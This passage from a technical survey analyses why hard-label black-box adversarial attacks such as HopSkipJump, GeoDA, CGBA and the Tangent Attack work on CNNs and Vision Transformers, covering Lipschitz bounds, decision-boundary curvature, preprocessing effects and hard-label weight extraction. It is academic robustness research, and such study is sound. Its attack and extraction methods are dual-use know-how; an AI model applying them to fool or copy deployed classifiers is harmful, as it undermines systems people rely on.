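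For D = 768 numbers per token, ε = 10⁻⁶ and γ = 1, the bound is about 768,000, which Kim and colleagues describe as loose. With ε = 0, there is no finite Lipschitz constant.

Vision Transformers are smoother than common CNNs in one respect. Their usual activation function, GELU, has continuous second derivatives, as do softmax and layer normalisation with a positive ε. Each class score of a network built from these functions therefore also has a Lipschitz gradient on valid images, which ReLU networks generally lack.

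### The number of tokens

Castin and colleagues bound the constant of one attention head, a single copy of the operation above, for n tokens of length at most R:

$$L \le \sqrt{3}\,\|V\|\,\sqrt{\|A\|^2R^4(4n+1)+n}$$

With the other quantities fixed, the bound grows like √n, where n is the number of tokens. A 224 by 224 image cut into 16 by 16 patches gives 196 tokens, and most models add one more to collect information for classification, for a total of 197. A 384 by 384 image gives 577, which raises the bound by a factor of 1.7. The number of tokens is fixed for a given model and image size, so √n matters mainly when comparing models.

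Castin and colleagues show that the local constant can actually grow at this rate. When V leaves tokens unchanged and R isn't very small, some inputs reach a local constant of at least √(n−1)/2, which is 7 for 197 tokens. If all tokens are identical, however, the local constant is 1 for any n.

The upper bound is far higher. For the pretrained language models BERT and GPT-2, Castin and colleagues estimate a lower bound on ‖A‖R² of 100 to 1,000. Even with ‖A‖R² = 100 and ‖V‖ = 1, the upper bound for 197 tokens is about 4,900. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) analyses the Jacobian of ViT-B-16, a standard Vision Transformer with 12 encoder layers. Multiplying 12 factors of 4,900, one for each layer, gives about 10⁴⁴, before counting any other part of the network.

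Castin and colleagues also computed local Lipschitz constants on passages of up to 100 tokens. In BERT, the constants grew with the number of tokens n, roughly like n^(1/4) on real text and like √n on inputs designed to make attention steep. In pretrained GPT-2, they sometimes grew faster than √n, apparently because the lengths of the token vectors changed with the length of the passage. These measurements cover single attention layers in language models, so they don't give the steepness of a whole image classifier.

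### Bounds that depend on the attention weights

Yudin and colleagues include the attention weights themselves in a local bound. Let X be the matrix of all tokens, P the matrix of attention weights, and mᵢ the spectral norm of the softmax Jacobian for token i. The Jacobian J of one head then satisfies

$$\|J\| \le \|V\|\left(\|P\| + 2\,\|X\|^2\,\|A\|\,\max_i m_i\right).$$

If p₁ and p₂ are the two largest weights for a token, mᵢ is at most p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂). It peaks at 0.5 when two tokens share all the weight equally. It is about 0.02 when one token has 99% of the weight and another has 1%, and about 0.005 when 197 tokens have equal weights. So attention is most sensitive when a small change can shift it from one token to another.

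For ViT-L, a larger Vision Transformer, Yudin and colleagues compared their estimate of mᵢ with exact values on ImageNet pictures. The mean relative error was 3.5%, against 85% for the best earlier estimate. Their bound on the whole attention Jacobian can grow in proportion to n, which is worse than √n, but they report that on several vision models it is tighter than earlier bounds. They also trained networks with a penalty on the softmax term, which reduced the slope of the whole network and improved robustness to attacks on small image datasets.

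### Networks trained to have a small constant

Some researchers build a Lipschitz bound into the network. For a CNN, one method divides each layer's weights by their spectral norm, so that no layer increases distances and the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Brau and colleagues compare such a classifier with the ResNet-56 on the same CIFAR-10 image. The bounded classifier's label is guaranteed to stay the same within a distance of 0.24, more than three times the distance at which the ResNet-56's label changes. This guarantee requires a reliable upper bound on each norm. The usual iterative method approaches the norm from below, so stopping it early makes the guaranteed radius too large.

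Transformers are harder to constrain than CNNs. Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product of query and key in the attention score with their negative squared distance, and used the same matrix to compute queries and keys. The resulting attention layer is Lipschitz even on unbounded inputs. In small language models, this change reduced accuracy only slightly, but dividing each attention layer's output by an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant reduced accuracy noticeably for a given number of layers.

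Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, limited the spectral norms of the weight matrices throughout training and removed layer normalisation. A 145-million-parameter language model with a Lipschitz bound below 10 reached 21.2% accuracy on internet text, against 39.4% for an unconstrained model. Matching the unconstrained model required a bound of 10²⁶⁴. That bound describes a worst case that the network does not come near on real text. Its largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the unconstrained model.

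A lower Lipschitz bound can still go with greater robustness. Newhouse and colleagues trained two fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 to the same accuracy of about 45%, one with a bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,619. The network with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy as the permitted change to the input grew. Brau and colleagues, however, know of no transformers with guaranteed radii comparable to those of CNNs.

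### How little a finite constant shows

On 8-bit images, even the label is a Lipschitz function. Two different 8-bit images are at least 1/255 apart, so if a change of label counts as 1, the ratio of output change to input change never exceeds 255. This is true of any classifier, even one that assigns each image a random but fixed label. The earlier result that labels can't be Lipschitz assumed that images can be arbitrarily close together, so it doesn't apply here.

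The argument that CNNs and Vision Transformers suit local decision-boundary attacks because they are Lipschitz is incomplete. It also needs an estimate of how much the score margin changes over the length of a probe or a step. Global Lipschitz bounds are too large to provide one, ranging from hundreds of millions for a modest CNN to values such as 10⁴⁴.

The success of attacks is indirect evidence about whether these networks are Lipschitz. *Query-Efficient Hard-Label Black-Box Attack against Vision Transformers* (Zhou, Shi and Wang, 2024) adapts Sign-OPT to search among low-frequency patterns within square blocks of the image. Sign-OPT relies on a ray distance that changes gradually. On DeiT-T, a small Vision Transformer, the average final ℓ2 change was 3.18 with 16 by 16 blocks and 3.65 with 8 by 8 blocks. Attention has no global Lipschitz constant, but this evidently didn't prevent the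 search from working. The result doesn't show that the scores change slowly, because a ray-search attack needs a regular boundary but can tolerate a margin that changes steeply.

### Rounding, resizing and compression

An image often passes through other software before it reaches the network. If that software rounds pixel values to 8 bits, the attacker observes the sign of S(q(x)), where q rounds each value to the nearest multiple of 1/255. The function q is constant on small cubes and jumps from one cube to the next, so S(q(x)) is generally discontinuous, however small the network's Lipschitz constant L is.

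Rounding moves each value by at most 1/510, so it moves a 224 by 224 colour image by at most 388/510, or 0.76. Applying this to both images gives

$$|S(q(x))-S(q(x'))| \le L\,(\|x-x'\| + 1.52).$$

The extra 1.52 makes little difference for images 10 units apart, but it dominates for images 0.1 apart. At that distance, the margin may stay the same or change as much as it could between images 1.62 apart.

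Rounding to 8 bits matters most for the random probes that estimate the normal vector. Suppose an attack starts from an 8-bit image next to the boundary and uses a probe radius δ of 0.1. A random direction spreads this length over 150,528 pixel values, so each changes by about 0.00026, far less than the 0.00196 needed to round to the next level. Rounding returns every probe to the starting image, so all the labels agree and the average of the probes is a random direction unrelated to the normal vector. A typical pixel value changes level only when δ reaches about 0.76.

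Bisection usually ends at a point whose pixel values lie between levels. If these values are spread evenly between levels, a probe of length 0.1 pushes about 5% of them across a rounding threshold, and each of these jumps by a full level. After rounding, the change is about 0.35 long, and the cosine of its angle with the intended direction is about 0.29. Each label still gives some information about the normal vector, but less than it would without rounding. Rounding distorts longer probes less, but they require the boundary to be nearly flat over a longer distance.

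Resizing an image from 448 by 448 to 224 by 224 by averaging each 2 by 2 block is a linear operation with Lipschitz constant 1/2, so the scores remain Lipschitz. But it reduces 602,112 values to 150,528, so at least 451,584 independent directions have no effect on the label, however far the image moves along them. A random probe keeps only about a quarter of its length after resizing.

JPEG compression is a coarser form of rounding. It converts each 8 by 8 block into 64 frequency coefficients, divides each by a step size and rounds the result. Suppose the step is 16 levels, a plausible value for low frequencies at medium quality, and the coefficients of the starting image are already rounded. A coefficient must then move by half a step, 8/255 or about 0.031, before it rounds to a different value. If every coefficient had this step, a random probe would need a length of about 12 to move a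 typical coefficient that far, nearly four times the average final change that Zhou and colleagues report for DeiT-T.

Rounding, resizing and JPEG compression with fixed settings are all deterministic, so an attacker can't average out their effects by repeating a query.

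## What bounded curvature requires

Local attacks treat the decision boundary as a plane near a boundary point. The distance over which this approximation holds depends on the boundary's curvature, which Lipschitz continuity of the scores doesn't limit. A curvature bound helps an attack only if the smallest radius of curvature it allows is large compared with the distance from the original image to the boundary.

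### Principal and mean curvature

Let p be a boundary point where the gradient of the score margin S is nonzero. The normal vector at p is n = ∇S/‖∇S‖, which points into the wrongly labelled region. The Hessian ∇²S, the matrix of second derivatives of S, describes how the gradient changes from point to point.

Now move a short distance t from p in a direction v of length one, perpendicular to n. To first order S stays at zero, and to second order it changes by ½t² vᵀ∇²S v. Returning to S = 0 takes a move along the normal of about that amount divided by ‖∇S‖. A circle of radius R departs from its tangent line by about t²/2R, so the matching quantity for the boundary is

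$$\kappa(v)=\frac{v^\top\,\nabla^2S(p)\,v}{\|\nabla S(p)\|}.$$

This is the curvature in direction v, and its size is one over a radius. It is positive where the boundary bends towards the original image's side and negative where it bends the other way. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sign convention.

To find the curvature in every direction at once, one projects the Hessian onto the tangent plane, which contains all directions perpendicular to n:

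$$\frac{P\,\nabla^2S(p)\,P}{\|\nabla S(p)\|},\qquad P=I-nn^\top$$

The principal curvatures are the eigenvalues of this matrix whose eigenvectors lie in the tangent plane. In d dimensions there are d − 1 of them, and the mean curvature is their average.

To check this on a sphere, suppose the original label covers a ball of radius r with centre c, so that S(x) = ‖x − c‖² − r². The Hessian is twice the identity matrix and the gradient on the boundary has length 2r, so the curvature is 2/(2r) = 1/r in every direction. If the ball is the wrongly labelled region instead, S changes sign and every curvature is −1/r.

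Multiplying S by any smooth positive function leaves these values unchanged. The gradient on the boundary scales by that factor, and so does the projected Hessian, because the projection removes the extra terms. The curvature is therefore the same whether it is computed from a network's raw scores or from its probabilities.

A boundary can have zero mean curvature without being flat. For example, a saddle with curvature 10 in one direction and −10 in another has a mean curvature of zero.

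### Smooth scores can have a sharply bent boundary

If the gradient of S has Lipschitz constant M, meaning that it changes by at most M per unit of distance, then vᵀ∇²S v is at most M in size. So

$$|\kappa(v)|\le\frac{M}{\|\nabla S(p)\|}.$$

If M = 4 and the gradient has length 2, the boundary's curvature is at most 2, so it bends no more sharply than a circle of radius 0.5. If the gradient has length 0.02, the bound rises to 200 and the radius can be as small as 0.005. The boundary can therefore bend sharply where the scores are smooth but nearly flat.

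The margin S = cy + x²/2, for two pixels x and y, reaches the bound. Its gradient has Lipschitz constant 1 whatever c is, but its boundary has curvature 1/c at the origin, which is 100 when c = 0.01. If S is plotted as a height above the x–y plane, the surface's curvature in the x direction is only about 1 at the same point, so the boundary can curve much more sharply than the score surface.

A large M allows high curvature but does not imply it. For example, multiplying a linear margin by a rapidly varying positive function makes M very large but leaves the boundary exactly flat.

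A common proxy for boundary curvature is the Hessian of the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Paiton and colleagues list a 2019 paper by Moosavi-Dezfooli and others that uses the Hessian of the cross-entropy loss. For two classes and raw scores, this loss is log(1 + e^S), and its Hessian is

$$\sigma\,\nabla^2S+\sigma(1-\sigma)\,\nabla S\,\nabla S^\top,$$

where σ is the probability of the wrong class. For a linear classifier, the first term is zero and the boundary is flat. But if the gradient has length 10, the second term still gives the loss Hessian an eigenvalue of 25 on the boundary, where σ = 0.5. At a confidently classified image with S = −10, σ is about 0.000045, so both terms are tiny however sharply the boundary bends further out. On the boundary itself, projecting the loss Hessian and dividing by the length of the loss gradient gives the correct curvature. Without those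 two operations, its size is a poor guide to the boundary's shape.

The curvature formula requires second derivatives. A ReLU network's scores are linear on each of many small regions, so its boundary consists of flat pieces joined at creases. The formula gives zero on the flat pieces and is undefined at the creases, where the boundary turns abruptly. Paiton and colleagues avoided this problem by training networks with ELU, a smoother alternative to ReLU. For a ReLU network, the relevant measure is how far the boundary turns over the length of an attack's probe or step.

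### A dispute over the formula

Paiton and colleagues report that earlier papers computed principal curvatures incorrectly. They tested several formulas on spheres of radius r = 0.1, 1 and 10 in 2, 5 and 10 dimensions, and averaged the absolute difference between each computed curvature and the true value, 1/r. Their own method was accurate to within rounding error. The formula Poole and colleagues used in 2016, the projected Hessian divided by the length of the gradient, gave average errors between 0.01 and 5.

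All nine of those errors equal 1/(nr), where n is the number of dimensions. For example, the error is 5 for n = 2 and r = 0.1, and 0.01 for n = 10 and r = 10. A single spurious zero eigenvalue would produce exactly this pattern. The projected Hessian has n eigenvalues, but the boundary has only n − 1 principal curvatures. The extra eigenvalue belongs to the normal direction, and the projection sets it to zero. Its error is 1/r and the others have no error, so the average error over all n eigenvalues is 1/(nr).

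This is a calculation from the published errors, and Paiton and colleagues do not report it. It suggests that the 2016 formula is right once the zero is discarded. Their derivation also reaches the same expression, the Hessian on tangent directions divided by the gradient's length, before they rewrite it for computation. For a 32 by 32 colour image, keeping the zero would change the mean curvature by only one part in 3,072, but it would make the product of all the curvatures zero.

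The test also covers a formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis, with errors of up to 150,000. Paiton and colleagues print the projection as I − ∇S∇Sᵀ, which is a true projection only if the gradient has length one. This defect may be only a slip of notation, and it doesn't explain the size of the errors. On a circle of radius 1, the printed formula gives an average error of 4, but the reported error is 24. All nine reported errors match, to the digits given, the errors produced by subtracting the squared length of the gradient from every entry of the identity matrix. The test code may therefore contain a separate mistake.

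### Curvature times distance

A step of length t along the tangent plane ends about κt²/2 away from the boundary. With κ = 0.1 and t = 1, that distance is 0.05, so the boundary is nearly flat at that scale. With κ = 10, the boundary bends like a circle of radius 0.1, and a step of length 1 is far too long for the tangent plane to approximate the boundary.

Whether a curvature κ of 0.1 is low depends on the distance D from the original image to the boundary. Scaling everything up tenfold multiplies D by ten and divides κ by ten, but leaves the product κD and the attack problem unchanged. An attack typically has to move sideways by a distance comparable to D, so the plane approximating the boundary is off by about κD²/2, which is a fraction κD/2 of D.

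This helps explain why the flat approximation improves during an attack. Chen and colleagues tested HopSkipJump on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, and the median distance in untargeted attacks was 9.75 after 1,000 queries and 0.84 after 20,000. If the curvature were 0.1 throughout, the product of distance and curvature would fall from about 1 to 0.08. In targeted attacks, the median distance after 1,000 queries was 72, which would give a product of about 7 at the same curvature.

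The distance also limits how sharply the boundary can bend around the image. Let p be the nearest boundary point, at distance D. A boundary point reached by moving t sideways from p lies at a squared distance of about

$$\left(D-\tfrac12\kappa t^2\right)^2+t^2\approx D^2+(1-\kappa D)\,t^2$$

from the image. Since no boundary point is closer than D, κD can't exceed 1. Paiton and colleagues state the same limit: at the nearest point, a boundary that bends towards the image must have a radius of curvature at least as large as the distance. There is no such limit on a boundary that bends the other way. A thin spike of wrong labels pointing at the image can have a tip of any sharpness.

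The same reasoning applies to corners where three classes meet. Suppose the boundary between each pair of classes is flat. The original label then covers a convex polyhedron around the image, and a sphere growing from the image touches a face of the polyhedron before it can reach a corner. The nearest boundary point in an untargeted attack therefore has a normal vector. In a targeted attack, the target class covers a convex polyhedron elsewhere, and the point of that polyhedron nearest the image may well be a corner, which has no single normal vector. *CGBA* reports that boundaries often have higher curvature in targeted attacks, and such corners may be part of the reason.

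### Estimating the normal vector

Curvature is not the only source of error, since random probes estimate the normal vector poorly even on a flat boundary. The analysis in *GeoDA* uses probes whose coordinates are independent normal variables with variance 1. After the signs of the correctly labelled probes have been reversed, each probe has an average component of √(2/π), or about 0.80, along the true normal. The sideways components of N probes don't cancel completely, and leave a random remainder of length about √(d/N). The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true normal therefore matches the earlier formula when N is much smaller than d:

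$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\pi d/2N}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{2N}{\pi d}}\quad\text{for } N\ll d.$$

For 100 probes in 150,528 dimensions, the cosine is about 0.02. Reaching 0.5 would take about 79,000 probes, and reaching 0.9 about a million. Bounding the curvature, however tightly, does not reduce this error.

Curvature can cause a separate problem by making nearly all the labels agree. In high dimensions, a random probe of length δ ends only about δ/√d above or below the tangent plane. Over that length, the boundary curves away from the plane by about half the mean curvature times δ², because a random direction averages over all the principal curvatures. Once this shift exceeds δ/√d, most probes return the same label. With a mean curvature of 0.1 in 150,528 dimensions, the shift equals δ/√d when δ is about 0.05, and roughly 84% of the labels then agree.

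The mean is therefore the relevant curvature for probing. A boundary with curvature 10 in 100 directions and zero in the other 150,427 has a mean curvature below 0.007. Those bends barely affect most probes, although a long step along the boundary in one of the 100 directions would end far from it.

Chen and colleagues give a bound on the bias, the error that would remain after infinitely many probes. If the gradient of S has Lipschitz constant M near the boundary point p, the cosine of the angle between the expected estimate and the true normal is at least

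$$1-\frac{9M^2\delta^2d^2}{8\|\nabla S(p)\|^2}.$$

The bias vanishes as δ shrinks. HopSkipJump sets δ to the current distance from the original image divided by d. Call that distance a. Substituting δ = a/d cancels the dimension and leaves

$$1-\frac98\left(\frac{M a}{\|\nabla S(p)\|}\right)^2.$$

The quantity in brackets is the curvature bound times the distance. If it is 0.1, the cosine is at least 0.989. If it is 1, the lower bound on the cosine is negative and guarantees nothing. There is no such bound if the gradient is not Lipschitz or is zero at the boundary point.

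The guarantee is much weaker than it needs to be. By the definition of M, the curved terms in S are at most Mδ²/2, so they can change a probe's label only if the probe ends very close to the tangent plane. At HopSkipJump's probe radius, with a product of 1 and 150,528 dimensions, about one probe in a thousand ends that close. Even if every changed label tilted the estimate the same way, the tilt would be less than a tenth of a degree. The formula allows for a much larger tilt, as if the affected probes could all point in one direction, which random directions in high dimensions don't do. At such small radii, sampling error is a far larger problem than curvature.

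However, such small radii require a starting point very close to the boundary, or nearly every probe returns the same label. If the current distance is 5, δ is about 0.00003 and a probe's typical height above the tangent plane is about 0.00000009, so the starting point must be at least that close to the boundary. Chen and colleagues therefore continue bisection until the interval is d^(−3/2) of its original length, which takes 26 queries for a 224 by 224 colour image.

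Rounding to 8 bits rules out such short probes. At the radius of 0.76 needed to change a typical pixel value, the labels remain reasonably balanced only if the mean curvature is below about 0.007. A boundary shaped like a sphere of radius 10 would far exceed this limit, even though it is nearly flat at distance 1.

When the labels are unbalanced, HopSkipJump subtracts their average before computing the estimate. If 180 of 200 probes return a wrong label, the average is 0.8. Each of the 180 gets a weight of 0.2 and each of the other 20 gets −1.8, so the rare labels count for more. Chen and colleagues prove that this reduces the estimate's variance once the expected label differs from zero by at least roughly 1/√B, where B is the number of probes.

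Attacks that probe only smooth, low-frequency patterns reduce sampling error but encounter more curvature. Suppose the patterns span an m-dimensional subspace, and the normal's projection onto it is q times as long as the normal itself. The cosine becomes about q√(2N/πm), which is an improvement if q > √(m/d). But within the subspace, a flat boundary is 1/q times as far away, and a curved one bends 1/q times as sharply, so the product κD grows by a factor of 1/q².

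In the *GeoDA* experiments on 350 ImageNet images and a ResNet-50, restricting the search to a low-frequency subspace helped most when queries were scarce. It reduced the median ℓ2 change from 11.76 to 8.16 after 1,000 queries, but only from 1.06 to 1.01 after 20,000.

### Moving to a closer boundary point

When the normal vector is exact and the boundary is flat, the attacks differ only in how they use that information. In the earlier example, the boundary was 3 units from the original image and the current point was 5 units from it. HopSkipJump's step of 3 units reduced that distance from 5 units to 3.6.

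Chen and colleagues prove that repeating this step works for two classes if the attacker knows the exact gradient of S. They assume that S is twice differentiable, that its gradient is Lipschitz throughout the ball around the original image that reaches out to the starting point, and that the gradient is longer than some fixed positive number everywhere on the boundary. Dividing the Lipschitz constant by that number bounds the curvature. Iteration t takes a step equal to the current distance times t^(−q), with q strictly between 1/4 and 1/2. The cosine of the angle between the normal and the line from the original image then approaches 1, with an error of order

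$$t^{-(1/2-q)}.$$

Convergence is slow. With q just above 1/4, halving the error takes about 16 times as many iterations. HopSkipJump sets its initial step length with q = 1/2, where the bound no longer shrinks, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the attack finds the closest boundary point overall.

Without the curvature bound, the conclusion can fail even when the attack succeeds. If the nearest point is the tip of a right-angled corner pointing at the image, the normals on both sides of the corner are at 45° to the line from the image. The cosine of that angle stays at 0.71 however close the attack comes to the tip.

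GeoDA searches outwards from the original image along the estimated normal until the label changes. On a flat boundary with an exact normal, this reaches the nearest point, 3 units away, in one iteration. On a curved boundary, the attack estimates the normal again at the new point and repeats the search. *GeoDA* proves that the distance converges to the minimum if each normal is estimated from unlimited queries and κD < 1, where κ is one over the radius of the ball that describes the boundary's sharpest bend. The paper introduces the attack with evidence that mean curvature is low, but the theorem requires curvature to be bounded in every direction.

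The proof treats the boundary as part of a sphere. On a sphere, each iteration multiplies the sideways offset from the nearest point by roughly κD, so the excess over the shortest distance is eventually multiplied by about (κD)² each time. For the disc of wrong labels used earlier, with radius 3 and its edge 2 units from the image, κD has magnitude 2/3. Starting 20° round the disc from the nearest point, the distances are 2.41, 2.23, 2.12 and 2.06, and the ratio of each excess to the previous one approaches 4/9. The proof in *GeoDA* derives a faster rate, 0.09 for these dimensions, but direct calculation gives 4/9 whether the image is inside or outside the sphere.

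A boundary that encloses the image can't have κD above 1 at its nearest point, so the condition mainly restricts boundaries that bulge towards the image. If the disc had radius 1 and were 2 units away, each iteration would double the offset and move the point to the other side, until the search missed the disc.

The condition κD < 1 isn't sufficient from every starting point either. If the starting point is 40° round the larger disc from the nearest point, a ray from the original image parallel to the normal there misses the disc, as does any ray more than 36.9° from the shortest line. The proof excludes this case by also requiring tan²θ to be at most 0.2/κD, where θ is the offset angle. For this disc, θ can be at most about 29°.

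For a limited number of queries, *GeoDA* bounds the remaining error by the sum of a part due to curvature and a part due to imprecise normals. Only the curvature part shrinks with each iteration. Errors in early normals matter less because later iterations correct them, so the best plan under this bound multiplies the number of queries by λ^(−2/3) at each iteration, where λ is the rate of convergence. The experiments use 70 queries in the first iteration and λ = 0.6, chosen by trial on ten images, so the number of queries grows by a factor of about 1.4 per iteration. Ten iterations use about 5,000 queries in total.

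The bound behind this plan is too loose to predict the final distance. For a normal estimated from N queries, the bound on the error is more than about √(d/N). That is about 12 for 1,000 queries on a 224 by 224 image, but two unit vectors are never more than 2 apart. The plan is still reasonable, and in the paper's comparison it did better than spreading the queries evenly.

The Tangent Attack of Ma and colleagues changes HopSkipJump's step. It draws a hemisphere of chosen radius around the current boundary point, on the wrongly labelled side, and looks for the point on it from which bisection ends nearest the original image. They prove that this point is a tangent point, where a line from the original image just touches the hemisphere, and that it lies in the plane containing the original image and the normal vector. In the running example, a hemisphere of radius 3 gives a new distance of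 3.1, while a HopSkipJump step of the same length gives 3.6.

The theorem treats the boundary as a plane, and the method works best if the whole hemisphere is wrongly labelled. The tangent point is risky because it is close to the boundary. In the example, it is 0.84 units beyond the plane and 2.88 units to the side. If the wrongly labelled region is a ball touching the plane at the current point, the tangent point lies outside the ball if the radius is below about 5.4. Bisection then has no wrongly labelled end to start from. HopSkipJump's point, 3 units straight ahead, is outside only if the radius is below 1.5. For curved boundaries, Ma and colleagues replace the hemisphere with half of an ellipsoid, which moves the tangent point further from the plane.

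CGBA needs no assumption about curvature to avoid moving farther from the original image. It searches along a semicircle whose diameter is the line from the original image to the current boundary point, in the plane containing this line and the estimated normal. Every other point on the semicircle is closer to the original image than the current point is, so any new crossing the search finds is an improvement. The path ends at the original image, which has the original label.

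On a flat boundary, the semicircle also passes through the nearest boundary point in that plane, because an angle inscribed in a semicircle is a right angle. In the running example, the search along the semicircle ends at distance 3. On the disc, one such search from the point 40° round, where GeoDA's search misses, reduces the distance from 3.32 to 2.12.

The semicircular search also works better when the estimate of the normal is poor. Suppose a flat boundary is 3 units away, the current point is 50 units away, and 100 probes have produced a normal with cosine 0.02. A straight search along that normal would meet the boundary at about 146 units, farther away than the current point. The semicircular search uses both the estimated normal and the current direction, and it ends at about 47 units. With the exact normal, either search would reach 3 units, so sampling error prevents nearly all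 the possible progress even when curvature is zero.

Curvature still affects how much CGBA gains. *CGBA* explains that the semicircle can leave a narrow wrongly labelled region at a point far from the best one. For such boundaries the paper proposes CGBA-H, which tries points on the semicircle at half the angle between the current direction and the normal, then a quarter, and so on, until it finds a wrong label. It then runs a binary search along the straight line from that point to the original image. CGBA-H gives up the flat-boundary shortcut to the nearest point, but it needs only one wrongly labelled point on the arc.

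## How curved the boundaries of trained networks are

Most CNNs in attack experiments use ReLU, so their boundaries consist of flat faces and bend only at the creases between them, where the curvature formula is undefined. Their average bending can still be measured, as in the example of a regular polygon with 100 sides drawn inside a circle of radius 1. Each side is about 0.063 long, and the outline turns by 3.6° at each corner. The curvature formula gives zero on every side, yet over a step of length 1 the outline is practically a circle with curvature 1. One can measure this bending by choosing two points a distance h apart along the outline and dividing the angle between their normals, in radians, by h. With h = 0.01, the result is 6.3 for the 16% of positions that have a corner between the points and zero for the rest, so the average is 1. As h shrinks, the largest value grows without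 limit but the average stays the same. For a ReLU network, "bounded curvature" can therefore only mean a limit on the average bending over the length of a probe or a step.

Pal and Vidal (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, treat the boundary near each image as flat. For ReLU networks, they require that no image lies within 2ε of a crease, where two faces of the boundary meet. Here ε is the largest change the attacker or the defender may make. They call this reasonable because such regions have measure zero, meaning they take up no volume. The creases do have measure zero, but the band around them does not. If a face is a strip 1 unit wide and ε is 0.1, the points within 0.2 of an edge make up 40% of the face. If the face is a ten-dimensional cube of side 1, they make up 99.4%. So creases may be close to almost every boundary point, and their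 effect depends on how sharply the boundary turns at each one.

Creases are distinct enough to reveal a network's weights. A ReLU network's boundary bends exactly where one neuron switches on or off, and with suitable scaling, the normals on the two sides of the crease differ by a multiple of that neuron's weights. Carlini and colleagues used this to extract weights in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024), presented at EUROCRYPT 2025. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) sped up the method and extended it to a small CNN with max pooling in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*. They needed about 21 million queries to recover the first layer of a network with 64 inputs. They assume a known architecture, arbitrary inputs and high-precision arithmetic. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really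 Polynomial?* (2025) points out that a neuron that is almost always active rarely produces a crease, and that finding such a crease becomes exponentially harder with depth.

GELU and softmax are smooth, so the boundary of a Vision Transformer has no creases and has finite curvature wherever the gradient of the score margin isn't zero. The curvature can still be very large. GELU resembles ReLU with a rounded corner, and large weights make the corner sharper. For example, the boundary t = GELU(100x)/100 is nearly flat on both sides of x = 0 and turns by about 45° over a distance of a few hundredths. Its curvature at x = 0 is about 57. For an attack that moves in steps of length 1, this bend is effectively the same as a ReLU crease.

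### Early claims of flatness

Alhussein Fawzi, Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and their co-authors studied how boundary curvature relates to robustness in a series of papers starting in 2016. Their 2016 paper was theoretical, as Sun notes in *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025). It proved how a bound on curvature affects robustness to different kinds of noise but didn't measure the curvature of boundaries.

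If a flat boundary's normal vector is projected onto a random m-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional input space, the projection has about √(m/d) of the vector's length. The boundary is therefore about √(d/m) times as far away within the subspace as in the full space. For 100 random dimensions and a 224 by 224 colour image, the factor is about 39. Curvature matters because a real boundary follows this rule only if it stays nearly flat over a distance many times longer than the shortest distance to it.

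Most of the later papers in the series concerned universal perturbations, single changes that make a classifier err on many different images. According to Paiton and colleagues, the curvature formula in a 2018 paper is the projected Hessian without division by the length of the gradient. Multiplying all the scores by ten would then multiply the computed curvature by ten, although the boundary wouldn't move. Such values can be used to compare how much a boundary bends in different directions at the same point, but they don't give a radius. Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier papers may have computed the right curvature for their particular cases. For ReLU networks, Moosavi-Dezfooli and his co-authors used finite differences, which measure bending over a chosen length, much as in the polygon example.

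According to Sun, GeoDA was among the first untargeted attacks to assume that a plane approximates the boundary. Attack designers thus adopted the assumption before anyone had published a careful measurement of the boundary's curvature.

### Measurements on CIFAR-10

Paiton and colleagues describe their study as the first comprehensive measurement of boundary curvature in nonlinear networks. They compared two CNNs on CIFAR-10, one a ResNet-50 and the other the larger WideResNet-70-16. Each had a normally trained version and an adversarially trained version, which was also trained on adversarial examples with changes of up to 0.5.

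For the curvature measurements, they trained new networks with ELU, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns a negative input x into eˣ − 1. ELU's second derivative jumps at zero, so the curvature is still undefined in places, but the boundary has no creases there. The change hardly affected accuracy, but networks with the same accuracy can have differently shaped boundaries, so the results apply to ReLU networks only by analogy.

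Computing every principal curvature requires the full Hessian, which has 9.4 million entries for a CIFAR-10 image and would have about 23 billion for a 224 by 224 colour image. Paiton and colleagues used 50 images for the ResNet-50 but only ten for the WideResNet because of the computation required.

Before measuring curvature, they mapped where the boundary is close. With full access to the network, they searched for the nearest wrong label, then for the nearest one in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on for 50 directions. In the normally trained network, the first direction led to a wrong label within 0.25 for 98% of correctly classified images, and the tenth did for 89%.

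A single flat boundary can't produce these distances. If the first direction leads to the nearest point of a plane, every perpendicular direction runs parallel to the plane and never meets it. The search may have missed the nearest point, but the error would have to be large. If the first direction meets a plane at 0.1 and nine others meet it at 0.25, the plane must be only 0.064 away.

One explanation is that the boundary curves around the image. Suppose the boundary is 0.1 from the image in one direction, which it meets at a right angle, and 0.25 away in a perpendicular direction. A circular arc through both points has a radius of 0.36, so curvature times distance, κD, is about 0.28. The other explanation is that the perpendicular directions lead to separate, nearly flat faces of the boundary. Paiton and colleagues found that nearby directions can lead to different wrong classes, so both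 explanations may be partly right.

Every measured boundary point had some directions in which the boundary curves around the image and others in which it curves away. On average, the normally trained network's boundary curves away from the image on both sides of the nearest point, like the surface of a ball with the wrong labels inside. The average curvature was stronger at boundary points on the way to an adversarial example than at points between two ordinary test images.

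The boundary also bends more in the directions where it is close to the image than in random directions. An attack's steps tend to follow those close directions, while its random probes reflect the mean curvature. The probes' labels can therefore fit a plane well even if the boundary curves away from it over the next step.

Adversarial training made the boundaries flatter, especially near the images. It had a much larger effect than switching from the ResNet to the WideResNet, although the effect was smaller in random directions. Since both networks are CNNs with skip connections, the comparison can't show how much a very different architecture would matter.

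Some of this flattening follows from the greater distance between the images and the boundary. Before adversarial training, the nearest boundary was within 0.25 of nearly all images. Training moved it outwards, to more than 0.5 away for 72% of the images the network classified correctly. At its nearest point, a distance D from the image, the boundary can bend round the image with a curvature of at most 1/D, which is 10 at a distance of 0.1 and about 1.4 at 0.7. This limit doesn't apply to bending away from the image, so the greater distance can't explain all of the flattening.

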